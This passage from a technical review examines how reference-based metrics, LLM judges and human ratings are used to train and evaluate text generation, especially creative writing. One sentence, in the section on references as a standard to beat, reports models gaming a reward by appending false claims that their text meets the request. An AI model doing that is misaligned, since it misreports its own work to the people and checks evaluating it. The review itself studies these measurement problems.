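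| Imitating the references, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on all three, and the results with random rewards show that the gain didn't come from the training procedure alone. In the last row, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the references word by word, did as well as BLEU training or better when it ran for as many steps. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, the benefit seems to come largely from having good references, and BLEU is one way to use them.

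The results of training with BLEU also depended on the choice of prompts. Chang and colleagues trained on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller trial with Qwen2.5-7B, training on 1,000 such prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 random prompts and 33.4 for the 1,000 easiest, which was slightly below the starting model's score. A low initial BLEU score may pick out the prompts where the model fails outright. In one example, the starting Qwen model answers a request for headlines about bio-energy with a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, the sort of mistake that any sensible reference can correct.

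The same trial varied who wrote the references. Training on Gemini's references gave 34.6, against 42.4 for Claude's and 45.3 for the original mixture of human and model texts. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512, so it could rarely match their length. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between a reference writer's agreement with human votes and the quality of the model trained on its texts, and call this moderately strong. But with only five reference writers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.94, which is too wide to show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

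#### People's verdict and the creative tasks

In Chang and colleagues' study, two co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-trained model in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second rater preferred the reward-trained model in 47.5% of pairs and the BLEU-trained model in fewer than 52.5% if that rater called any ties. The raters agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's κ of 0.34 over the 63 pairs where neither called a tie. The results are compatible with the two models being equally good, but the sample is too small to establish that.

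The BLEU-trained model did a little better in an automatic check of factual claims against web searches. It scored 54.2 on questions about history, and the reward-trained model scored 50.5. The scores were 89.0 and 87.0 on a set of long factual answers, and nearly equal on a third set. This fits the population example, where matching the reference meant giving the right number.

Fears that BLEU would damage creative writing did not come true, at least by the measure that Chang and colleagues used. WildBench, one of the four benchmarks, has a group of creative tasks:

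| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 47.2 | 61.9 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 60.4 | 54.1 | 66.8 |
| Reward model | 67.2 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| BLEU | 66.7 | 58.4 | 66.4 |

An LLM judge produced all of these scores, and no one has shown that its ratings of creative writing match readers' preferences here. The scores also measure the trained model, not BLEU. A model that learns to follow instructions and finish its answers will do better on creative prompts too, even if BLEU doesn't distinguish good stories from dull ones. The benchmark scores each answer separately, so it wouldn't show whether the model's stories had become more alike.

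### PrefBERT and long answers

A month later, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable verdict on similarity rewards in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Yapei Chang was also the lead author of the BLEU study. The team used GRPO to train two small Qwen models that could already follow instructions. The prompts included ELI5 questions and other requests with long answers, about 185 words on average.

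Li and colleagues' own reward, PrefBERT, also uses a reference. It is a small language model that takes the reference and the candidate as one input and predicts how a rater would score the candidate from one to five. They trained it on 19,000 rated answers, so it can learn which differences from a reference matter, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore apply a fixed formula. They compared these three rewards with a reward model that uses no reference. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers for the whole test set, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names.

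| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 38% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 42% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51% | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 32% | 710 |
| Imitating the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13% | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore, but people rated it slightly higher. People also disliked the very long answers that the reward model encouraged and GPT-4 rated highly. The models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to give generic answers. For example, when a prompt asked them to categorize three AI technologies, they often defined each one instead.

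PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 can't be the average of its ratings on the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), because it is lower than all of them. If the dataset ratings are right, PrefBERT leads ROUGE-L by about 0.35 points instead of 0.05, though it comes first among the trained models either way. Li and colleagues leave creative writing to future work.

### Why the verdicts differ

A third training study helps to explain the disagreement. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, first had models imitate references by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. They then had each model write five answers per prompt, used a metric or judge to find the best and the worst, and trained the model to prefer the best. Here are the three studies side by side, all with scores from LLM judges:

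| Study and starting model | Before training | After imitating the references | With a similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B (0 to 100) | 34.3 | 40.0 to 45.8 | 44.6 (BLEU) |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.59 | 3.37 (ROUGE-L), 3.49 (BERTScore) |
| Shi and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0 to 100) | 25.0 | 53.9 | 56.4 (ROUGE), 58.8 (BERTScore) |

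In Shi and colleagues' study, the similarity reward came after imitation, so its own contribution is the step from 53.9 to 56.4 or 58.8.

Whether a model improves by imitating the references is a rough test of whether they are better than what it already writes. Chang and colleagues started from a raw model that sometimes ignored the question, and Shi and colleagues had references from a far stronger writer. In both cases, imitating the references helped, and so did rewarding similarity to them. Li and colleagues started from a model that already gave decent answers, and many of their references were casual Reddit posts that they say may be poor or wrong. Imitating those references made the model much worse, and rewarding similarity to them made it slightly worse in GPT-4's ratings. Stiennon and colleagues' results on summaries fit the same pattern, since ROUGE stopped working as a measure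 of quality once the model wrote better summaries than the references.

Three studies can't rule out other causes. Chang and colleagues picked hard prompts and used BLEU, while Li and colleagues did neither. The metric's formula is probably not the main cause, though, because BERTScore with five references averaged 44.2 in Chang and colleagues' smaller trial, almost the same as BLEU's 45.3.

If this reading is right, a similarity reward mainly transfers skill from a better writer to the model. For stories, it could teach a weak model to produce something complete and on topic, but it would do little to improve a model that already writes as well as its references.

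Even with strong references, word overlap was a crude measure of quality. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model scored 56.4 when ROUGE judged the five answers, 67.5 when the model judged them itself without a reference, and 73.1 when it judged them with one. With a trained reward model as the judge, it scored 73.9.

### LLM judges with a reference

Shi and colleagues ask a judge which of two answers follows the instruction better, rather than measuring overlap with a reference. In the prompt, they present the reference as an example of a successful answer and tell the judge to check facts against it. They tested this on 11 open models and five datasets of human preferences, using references written by GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for their own prompt without a reference. Telling the judge how to use the reference mattered, since an older prompt by Lyu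 and colleagues that supplied one with less guidance reached 74.8%. Asking only which answer was more similar to the reference gave 77.7%.

Much of the gain came from weak judges. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only rose from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o's rose from 86.8% to 87.6% when it used references it had written itself. So a reference largely gives a weak judge the knowledge of a stronger one, and GPT-4o without a reference was still more accurate than the average weak judge with one. But using a weak judge with references can save money. Shi and colleagues' training required 600,000 comparisons but only 60,000 references, which cost about 40 dollars.

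None of the five datasets tests fiction writing. Two check whether an answer follows an instruction, one covers summaries, and two mix different kinds of requests. Shi and colleagues kept only the summary comparisons on which all annotators agreed, and they left out Lyu and colleagues' brainstorming and open questions, partly because these were more subjective. These choices make the test cleaner but remove many of the cases where readers' tastes differ. The judge is also prompted to mark down content that goes beyond the reference. This makes sense for factual answers, but in a story it could count against every new event.

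Lyu and colleagues' own results come closer to creative writing, since their "generation" category includes requests such as one for a poem about tacos. Closed questions are those that can be answered from a supplied passage. They collected four human judgments on each of 1,752 pairs of answers, and the raters didn't see the human-written reference.

| Method | Generation | Brainstorming | Closed questions |
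|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9% | 46.3% | 41.1% |
| ROUGE | 58.0% | 52.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no reference | 63.9% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with reference | 63.1% | 65.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no reference | 64.1% | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with reference | 70.3% | 62.5% | 73.0% |
| One person against the others | 66.3% | 62.6% | 71.9% |

On closed questions, ROUGE nearly matched a human rater and beat both judges that had no reference. On generation and brainstorming, it was only a few points above random choice. The reference helped both judges on closed questions, but on generation it helped Llama 3.1 70B and slightly hurt the other three judges that Lyu and colleagues tried. Each category averages only about 160 pairs, and the scores for random choice show how much results can vary by chance, so a difference of a few points means little. ROUGE's drop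 from closed questions to generation and brainstorming is large enough to take seriously.

Shi and colleagues' training results also vary by task. References greatly improved both models on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they improved Llama considerably but Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more training before it can make good use of a reference on an open-ended task.

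Shi and colleagues describe RevisEval, a 2025 method that creates a reference adapted to each response it evaluates instead of using a fixed one. If the response is a story, the reference could in principle keep its plot.

### References as a standard to beat

Researchers who train models on creative writing disagree about whether to use references. *Writing-Zero* (2025) puts tasks on a scale from mathematics to creative writing, which it treats as having no reference answer. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) takes the same view of storytelling. Both use rewards that don't require references, but these rewards have their own problems. *Writing-Zero* describes models that learn to append long explanations of how well their text meets the request, even when it doesn't.

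Other projects keep the reference but change how the judge uses it. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) has GPT-4.1 score short passages from 1 to 10 against a fixed reference text, mainly for coherence. The task is to write four paragraphs that end with four given sentences, so the reference can show how to connect them without determining the content. *R2-Write* (2026) has an LLM judge compare each text with a high-quality reference on criteria written for the task. A text can win this kind of comparison even if it differs completely from the reference, which is impossible with a similarity score.

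The quality of the reference then determines how hard it is to beat. *Writing-RL* (2025) tested this on long-form writing. When the references were the model's own earlier texts, the model soon beat them nearly every time and had nothing more to learn from them. With the best available texts as references, it won so rarely at first that training became unstable. A fixed set of references becomes too easy as the model improves, so *Writing-RL* argues for references that get harder to beat during training.

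## How reliable the human ratings are, and whose they are

Three online workers rated a human-written story about an exterminator from the HANNA dataset. They gave it 5, 2 and 4 for coherence and 1, 3 and 4 for complexity. Even a perfect measure of coherence would have differed from at least two of the coherence ratings, and a correlation study would have treated those differences as errors in the measure.

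### How far random error lowers a correlation

Classical test theory treats random errors as unrelated to each other and to the true scores, so on average they add nothing to the covariance of metric scores and human ratings. But they do widen the spread of each measure, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads. The result is the attenuation formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \cdot \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{metric}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{human}}}$$

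The reliability of a formula such as BLEU can be set to 1 here, so the ceiling on its correlation with human ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Chhun and colleagues published that reliability for the average of HANNA's three raters. The table adds the ceiling it implies and the highest correlation that any of their 72 metrics reached across individual stories.

| Criterion | Reliability | Ceiling | Best metric |
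|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A correlation of 0.38 with coherence is stronger than it looks, because it is about 70% of the ceiling, the correlation a perfect metric could have reached. The ceilings are rough estimates. For coherence, the 95% interval for the reliability is 0.10 to 0.48, which puts the ceiling between 0.32 and 0.69. The reliabilities also seem to cover the human stories, which people rated much higher than the rest. Including them widens the spread of true scores and raises the reliability, so the ceiling for machine stories alone is probably lower.

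A correlation near zero, such as BLEU's on OpenMEVA's stories, stays near zero after the correction, whatever plausible ceiling it is divided by.

More raters raise the ceiling. If one rater has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $k$ raters has

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

A single rater's reliability, calculated from HANNA's figures, is about 0.12 for coherence and 0.22 for engagement. Reaching 0.8 would take roughly 29 raters per story for coherence and 14 for engagement.

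Random error in the ratings affects comparisons of systems much less, because it also averages out over stories. HANNA's system averages for coherence have a margin of error of about 0.15 points. If the systems' true averages had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the reliability of those averages would be about 0.94, and the ceiling on a metric's correlation with them would be about 0.97. Random error could therefore explain a weak correlation over single stories, but it is unlikely to explain one over systems.

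All of this assumes that the errors are random. A preference that all raters share, such as one for long stories, increases their agreement, and the formula counts it as part of the true score. Averaging over stories doesn't remove a rater's habits either. Three workers supplied 2,490 of HANNA's 3,168 sets of ratings, so its ranking of systems depends heavily on their habits.

### Crowd workers and English teachers

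Most research on open-ended writing gets its ratings from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reviewed 45 papers that did this. Thirty-two didn't report the qualifications they required of workers, and 14 didn't report how many people rated each text.

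Karpinska and colleagues then ran a typical evaluation themselves, using 200 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with a human story and one by GPT-2. They cut all the stories to at most 150 words, and three workers rated each one from one to five. To test whether the results would repeat, they had the human stories rated on three different days by different workers with the same qualifications. The average for likability was 3.37 on the first day, 3.73 on the second and 3.42 on the third. GPT-2's stories, rated by another group of workers, averaged 3.42, so the human stories scored lower than GPT-2's on the first day, higher on the second and the same on the third.

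The difference between human and machine stories became clear when workers saw both stories for a prompt side by side, and also when the raters were three hired English teachers, who rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. Each cell gives the average rating for the human stories, then for GPT-2's.

| Raters | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37 to 3.73 / 3.42 |
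| Workers, side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Karpinska and colleagues recommend expert raters where possible, and the extra cost was small, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for crowd workers. But part of the teachers' advantage may not come from training. The same three teachers rated both sets of stories, so they could compare GPT-2's stories with the human ones they had already read. The crowd workers who rated one story at a time were different people for each set, so they couldn't make that comparison.

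Neither change raised agreement on individual stories much. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between −0.03 and 0.14 for coherence when workers saw one human story at a time. When they saw human and GPT-2 stories side by side, it was 0.07 for the human stories and 0.04 for GPT-2's. The teachers reached only 0.14 and 0.17, respectively. So the teachers' average ratings clearly separated the two sources, but their ratings were a poor guide to which of two GPT-2 stories was more coherent. Such ratings are therefore a reliable basis for checking how a metric compares systems, but a much weaker one for checking its scores on single texts.

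Some of the noise in the ratings comes from careless workers. Karpinska and colleagues worked out the real time spent per story from the gaps between submissions, and found that workers with a median below 40 seconds supplied about 42% of the ratings. For one worker, Mechanical Turk reported an average of 360 seconds, but the true figure was 22.

The side-by-side design looks like an improvement because it puts human stories on top, but this reasoning assumes that the human stories are better. That was a safe assumption with GPT-2, but the ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected show that it isn't with recent models. Some researchers still rely on it when they test metrics. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) labelled 150 human plots creative and 150 machine plots uncreative, then tested metrics against those labels. When they checked a sample of pairs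 from this and two other datasets, annotators agreed with the labels 73% of the time.

The features crowd workers pay attention to are a separate problem from how carefully they read. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 workers to read five short texts each and say whether a person or a machine had written them. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. On stories, accuracy fell from 62% to 48%.

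The workers may have failed to spot the machine because GPT-3's stories were as good as the unfiltered Reddit stories beside them, so this failure doesn't prove that they can't judge writing. Their explanations are more worrying. In a sample of 150, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. Some workers cited a feature such as formality as proof of a human author, while others cited it as proof of a machine. A short training with three worked examples doubled the share of reasons about content to 50%, but accuracy rose only to 55% and α stayed at or below 0.11.

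The choice of rater matters more for longer or harder texts. According to the 2022 survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, crowd workers can rate some qualities adequately if researchers interpret the results carefully, but rating usefulness and the absence of repetition requires experts.

### When experts and general readers want different things

If experts differed from crowd workers only in being more careful, the two groups would have the same average preferences, and the experts' would be less noisy. The best test of this is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which experts and general readers judged the same pairs of texts. Twenty-eight writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet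 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged the passages without knowing which came from a machine. No writer judged their own work.

The paper reports that the odds ratio for choosing the AI passage as better written was 0.13 for MFA readers and 1.82 for general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds and so somewhat overstates the preference. The table converts the ratios to plain shares. "Fine-tuned" refers to a second experiment, which used copies of GPT-4o trained further on the complete works of the author they were to imitate. κ measures agreement within each group, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

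| Readers | Chose prompted AI | κ | Chose fine-tuned AI | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |

With prompted AI, the two groups were on opposite sides. More ratings from general readers would only have made the 57% more precise.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the reasons that experts and a smaller group of 131 lay judges gave for their judgments. The texts and the expert judgments appear to be the same, so this isn't a replication. Lay judges praised passages that flowed and were easy to follow. Experts wrote more, quoted more, and discussed the narrator's perspective and how particular images or sentence rhythms served the whole piece. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing very long sentences.

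The two groups may differ in more than taste. The experts earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality, and the general readers about $15 an hour, so the experts had more reason to take their time. Like the people whose writing they were judging, the experts had trained in MFA programmes. They also seem to have reacted partly to the habits of AI prose. Among prompted passages, those that an AI detector scored as more machine-like did worse with the experts, while general readers hardly minded. After fine-tuning removed most of those habits, the experts' preference reversed. The gap between the groups narrowed but remained statistically significant.

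Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide weaker evidence in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They had GPT-5 mark the novel expressions in pairs of passages and tested whether people preferred the passage with more of them. Novelty as judged by GPT-5 predicted the preferences of expert writers (odds ratio 1.88, p = 0.014) but only marginally predicted those of a crowd (1.24, p = 0.054). The crowd was less likely to prefer passages with more expressions that GPT-5 marked as not fitting their context (0.77, p = 0.020), but these expressions made no detectable difference to the experts.

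Only one of the two novelty effects is significant, but that doesn't show that the experts and the crowd differ. A direct comparison of the effects, using the published standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.14 if both are on the same scale. The groups also judged different material. The experts compared imitations by MFA writers with imitations by language models, while the crowd compared pairs of chatbot texts from Chatbot Arena, so the type of text could explain the contrast as easily as the type of reader.

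### Telling noise from taste

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' κ of 0.08 to diverse tastes, but κ alone isn't enough to tell whether tastes differed or readers answered nearly at random. If 57% of readers always preferred the AI passage and 43% always preferred the human one, each reader would be perfectly consistent, yet the votes on every pair of passages would split 57 to 43 and κ would be 0. The result would be the same if every reader chose at random, with a 57% chance of picking the AI passage.

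A fuller model of a rating makes it clear what is missing. Let $x_{ij}$ be reader $j$'s rating of text $i$:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + t_i + a_j + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $t_i$ is how much readers in general like the text, and $a_j$ is how lenient the reader is. The term $d_{ij}$ is this reader's particular liking for this text, and $e_{ij}$ is momentary error that would differ on another day. When each reader rates each text once, we can see only the sum of $d_{ij}$ and $e_{ij}$. To separate them, the same reader has to rate the same text again.

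Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers re-rate 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. In about 20% of cases, a teacher contradicted their own earlier rating, which is noise. The teachers then discussed the stories on which they still differed. They reached a consensus on 80% of these and attributed the rest to differences in strictness. This suggests that much of their disagreement was not a matter of taste. But the exercise covered only grammar, coherence and relevance. Karpinska and colleagues considered likability, where taste would matter most, too subjective to include. The teachers may also have agreed out of politeness.

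In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) also tested whether a reader's choices follow a pattern. They collected ratings by 101 readers from five datasets, including HANNA. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes of mood. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most, and found two groups. Readability and sentence structure mattered to the first group, who were mostly lay readers. Themes, rhetoric and emotional movement mattered to the second, who were mostly critics and professional writers. Literature students fell into both groups.

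Marco and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is meaningful and that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. But the lay readers and the critics read different stories, and a feature can help predict preferences only if it varies among the stories a reader saw. The split into two groups may therefore partly reflect differences between the datasets. The experiment with MFA and general readers doesn't have this problem.

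Experts don't share a single taste either. In another part of Saakyan and colleagues' study, 26 professional writers marked novel expressions in short passages, usually three writers to a passage. The published agreement of 0.78 is high only because it comes from a version of κ that assumes 50% agreement by chance. It corresponds to actual agreement of 89%. The writers marked only 7% of expressions as novel, and two people who each marked 7% at random would agree 87% of the time.

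### What averaging does to differences of taste

Averaging makes random lapses cancel out, so the result comes closer to what the readers really think. It can't do that for differences of taste, because there is no single opinion underneath. Suppose that one group of readers likes plain stories and another likes experimental ones, and that everybody finds a third story acceptable:

| Story | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average, 70% group 1 | Average, 50% each | Average, 30% group 1 |
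|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Experimental | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Acceptable | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A different story wins for each mix of readers, and when the groups are equal in size, the winner is no reader's favorite. A metric that perfectly matched the averages in the middle column would therefore pick the wrong story for every reader.

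Averaging also makes the ratings look more reliable than any one reader's choices are. If κ is treated as the reliability of one general reader's choice between a prompted AI passage and a human one, the average of the 19 general readers who judged each pair has a reliability of about 0.62. A metric could correlate with that average at up to 0.79, but with a single reader's choices at no more than about 0.28. The average of three MFA readers is slightly more reliable, at about 0.68, but it measures what MFA-trained readers like.

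Majority voting also hides minority judgments. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred the human passage over prompted AI in 82.7% of pairs when a majority of three votes decided each pair. About 73% of the individual judgments favored the human passage.

Researchers who write only that a metric "correlates with human preference" therefore leave out whose preference they measured. On the pairs with prompted AI, a rule that always picks the AI passage agrees with 57% of general readers' judgments of quality but only 27% of MFA readers', so it would look mildly useful if tested on the first group and worse than chance if tested on the second. The question matters too. General readers favoured the prompted AI passages for quality but were evenly split on which passage was closer to the original author's style. The rating format also affects the result. Karpinska and colleagues'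 workers saw little difference in relevance between human and GPT-2 stories when they rated them one at a time, but a gap of 0.8 points when they rated them side by side. Anyone who reports a correlation for stories should state who the raters were, what they were asked and how the texts were presented, and should give separate figures for experts and general readers where both have rated the texts.

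## What a high correlation cannot show

Suppose a study covers 200 story-generation systems with no outliers, uses enough expert raters to make their average ratings reliable, and finds that a metric correlates with those ratings at 0.9. The metric's scores clearly track these raters' judgments of these systems, but the metric may still measure something other than quality. A developer who uses it to choose between two versions of a system may choose the worse one.

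### Length as a third variable

Two scores can correlate because both depend on a third variable. Suppose that, over a set of stories, a metric $m$ correlates with human ratings $h$ at 0.5 and with length $l$ at 0.8, while the ratings correlate with length at 0.6. The partial correlation estimates how much of the first correlation is left among stories of equal length:

$$r_{mh\cdot l} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{ml}\,r_{hl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ml}^2)(1-r_{hl}^2)}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64}} \approx 0.04$$

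A metric that mostly tracks length would be almost useless for choosing between two stories of the same length. On HANNA's stories, chrF matched the complexity ratings only slightly better than a word count did, so it could be such a metric.

But length may be part of what makes a story good. Readers may prefer a 600-word story to a 200-word one because it has room for a proper ending. Holding length constant then removes some of the quality that the metric had detected, and the metric looks worse than it is. The formula can't distinguish these two cases, but an experiment can. Researchers could pad a story with empty sentences and see whether the metric's score rises while readers' ratings don't. (The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the metric's correlation with length were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.14.)

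Length is one of several surface features that can predict human choices. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors that used only the surface form of two answers. On five public sets of comparisons, these predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. A metric could therefore match human choices that often without measuring anything about content. Removing the influence of length is also difficult. In RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the preferred answer could not be longer than the rejected one, so picking the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of pairs.

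This doesn't prove that the voters were superficial, because a well-organized answer looks different from a muddled one, and they may have had good reasons to prefer it.

### Chains of proxies

Hyeon and colleagues' test on children's books compared BERTScore mainly with LLM judges, and only a small check compared the judges with people. If a metric correlates with a judge at $r_1$ and the judge correlates with people at $r_2$, the metric's correlation with people must lie between these limits:

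$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If a metric correlates with a judge's scores at 0.7, and those scores correlate with quality at 0.7, the metric's correlation with quality can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.00. For example, suppose that a judge's score is an equal mix of a story's quality and its length, that the two are unrelated in the test set, and that the metric only counts words. The metric and quality each correlate with the judge's score at 0.71, but their correlation with each other is 0.

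Evidence on whether real judges prefer long texts is mixed. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) lists this preference as a known problem of LLM judges, but Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges that found length had a negligible effect.

The lower limit is a worst case, in which the metric matches the judge precisely where the judge is wrong. If the metric's errors were unrelated to the judge's, its correlation with people would be the product of the two correlations, 0.49. Higher correlations raise the lower limit. If both were 0.9, the metric's correlation with people would be at least 0.62. In the children's book test, the rank correlations were 0.70 between BERTScore and the judges and 0.86 between the judges and people. If both had come from the same systems and pages, BERTScore's rank correlation with people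 could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.97.

Human ratings are often a proxy too. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Only one paper compared systems' BLEU scores with how well their texts served a practical purpose, and all of those correlations were low or negative. None measured a system's effect on its real users. For stories, that could mean checking whether readers finish a story or come back for another. Reiter suggests that companies could help by publishing how BLEU correlates with the results of their A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a system.

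### Favouritism among systems

A correlation or an accuracy figure doesn't show which systems benefit from a metric's errors. Suppose people compare stories by systems A and B for 100 prompts and prefer A's story 48 times and B's 52 times. One metric agrees with them on 90 prompts, but all ten of its errors favour A, so A wins by 58 to 42. A second metric agrees with them on only 60 prompts, but 20 of its errors favour each system, so B wins by 52 to 48, as it did with people.

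To measure this, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, divide the change in A's winning margin by the number of errors:

$$\text{Favi-Score} = \frac{\text{margin according to the metric} - \text{margin according to people}}{\text{number of errors}}$$

The score runs from −2 to 2. The first metric above makes ten errors that turn a margin of −4 into +16, so it gets the maximum score of 2. The second scores 0. When the researchers tested metrics for chatbots, summaries and translations, every metric favoured some systems over others to some degree.

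COMET-22, a trained translation metric, ranked a human translation far lower than people did, and one machine system far higher. It also exaggerated a small difference between two systems. People preferred the first system's translation in 24.1% of cases and the second's in 18.6%, and called the rest ties. COMET-22 scored the first higher in 57.5% of cases and the second higher in 42.2%, because it hardly ever produces a tie. A significance test on its scores would therefore overstate the certainty of the difference, even though COMET-22 picked the right winner.

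A metric can favour some systems over others even when its system-level correlation with human judgments is very high. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examined XCOMET, the metric that had correlated best with human judgments in the 2023 WMT contest. The data cover 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems, including the four below. Raters deducted points for errors, so a rating closer to zero is better.

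| System | Human rating | Human rank | XCOMET | XCOMET rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | 1 | 0.889 | 2 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.31 | 2 | 0.893 | 1 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.43 | 12 | 0.820 | 15 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | 15 | 0.831 | 12 |

The XCOMET and human rankings of all 15 systems have a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and put 95 of the 105 pairs in the same order. But XCOMET scores NLLB-Greedy, which people rated worst, above ONLINE-M, which people rated more than a point better.

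The researchers also found that the same XCOMET score can mean different quality for different systems. A score of 0.7 corresponds to an average human rating of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT but −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy. They compare this to a measuring stick that changes length with the object. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because a metric that made the same kind of random errors for every system would show a similar gap. When a strong system's translation gets a low score, there is a good chance that the translation is fine and the score is too low. XCOMET's incorrect ranking of ONLINE-M and NLLB-Greedy is better evidence that it treats systems unequally, since random errors mostly average out over the 1,976 segments it scored for each system.

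Favouritism changes a ranking only if it is larger than the true difference between two systems. In the Favi-Score study, the amount of favouritism across pairs was only weakly related to whether the metric picked the right system (a Spearman correlation of −0.25). For stories, the risk is probably greatest when a language model writes the references, because a system from the same model family could get higher scores for its phrasing alone.

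### Correlations that don't transfer

A metric may also correlate well with human judgments on one set of texts and poorly on the next. Reiter lists BLEU's correlation with human rankings in ten successive WMT contests, all on news translation. For English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. For German to English, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.90. Some of this variation must be chance, because each contest has a limited number of systems, and some may come from WMT's change of correlation coefficient in 2014. But anyone who had validated BLEU on the 2013 English-to-German results would have overestimated its correlation with human rankings in 2014.

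The best version of ROUGE varies from study to study. Oliva and colleagues describe one study of news summaries in which ROUGE-1 was the weakest variant and ROUGE-4 the strongest, a later study that found ROUGE-1 the best, and a study of scientific articles in which longer word sequences worked better, especially ROUGE-3. The results also depend on the references. In another study they cite, ROUGE-L agreed better with ratings of faithfulness after researchers replaced the references with summaries by freelance writers.

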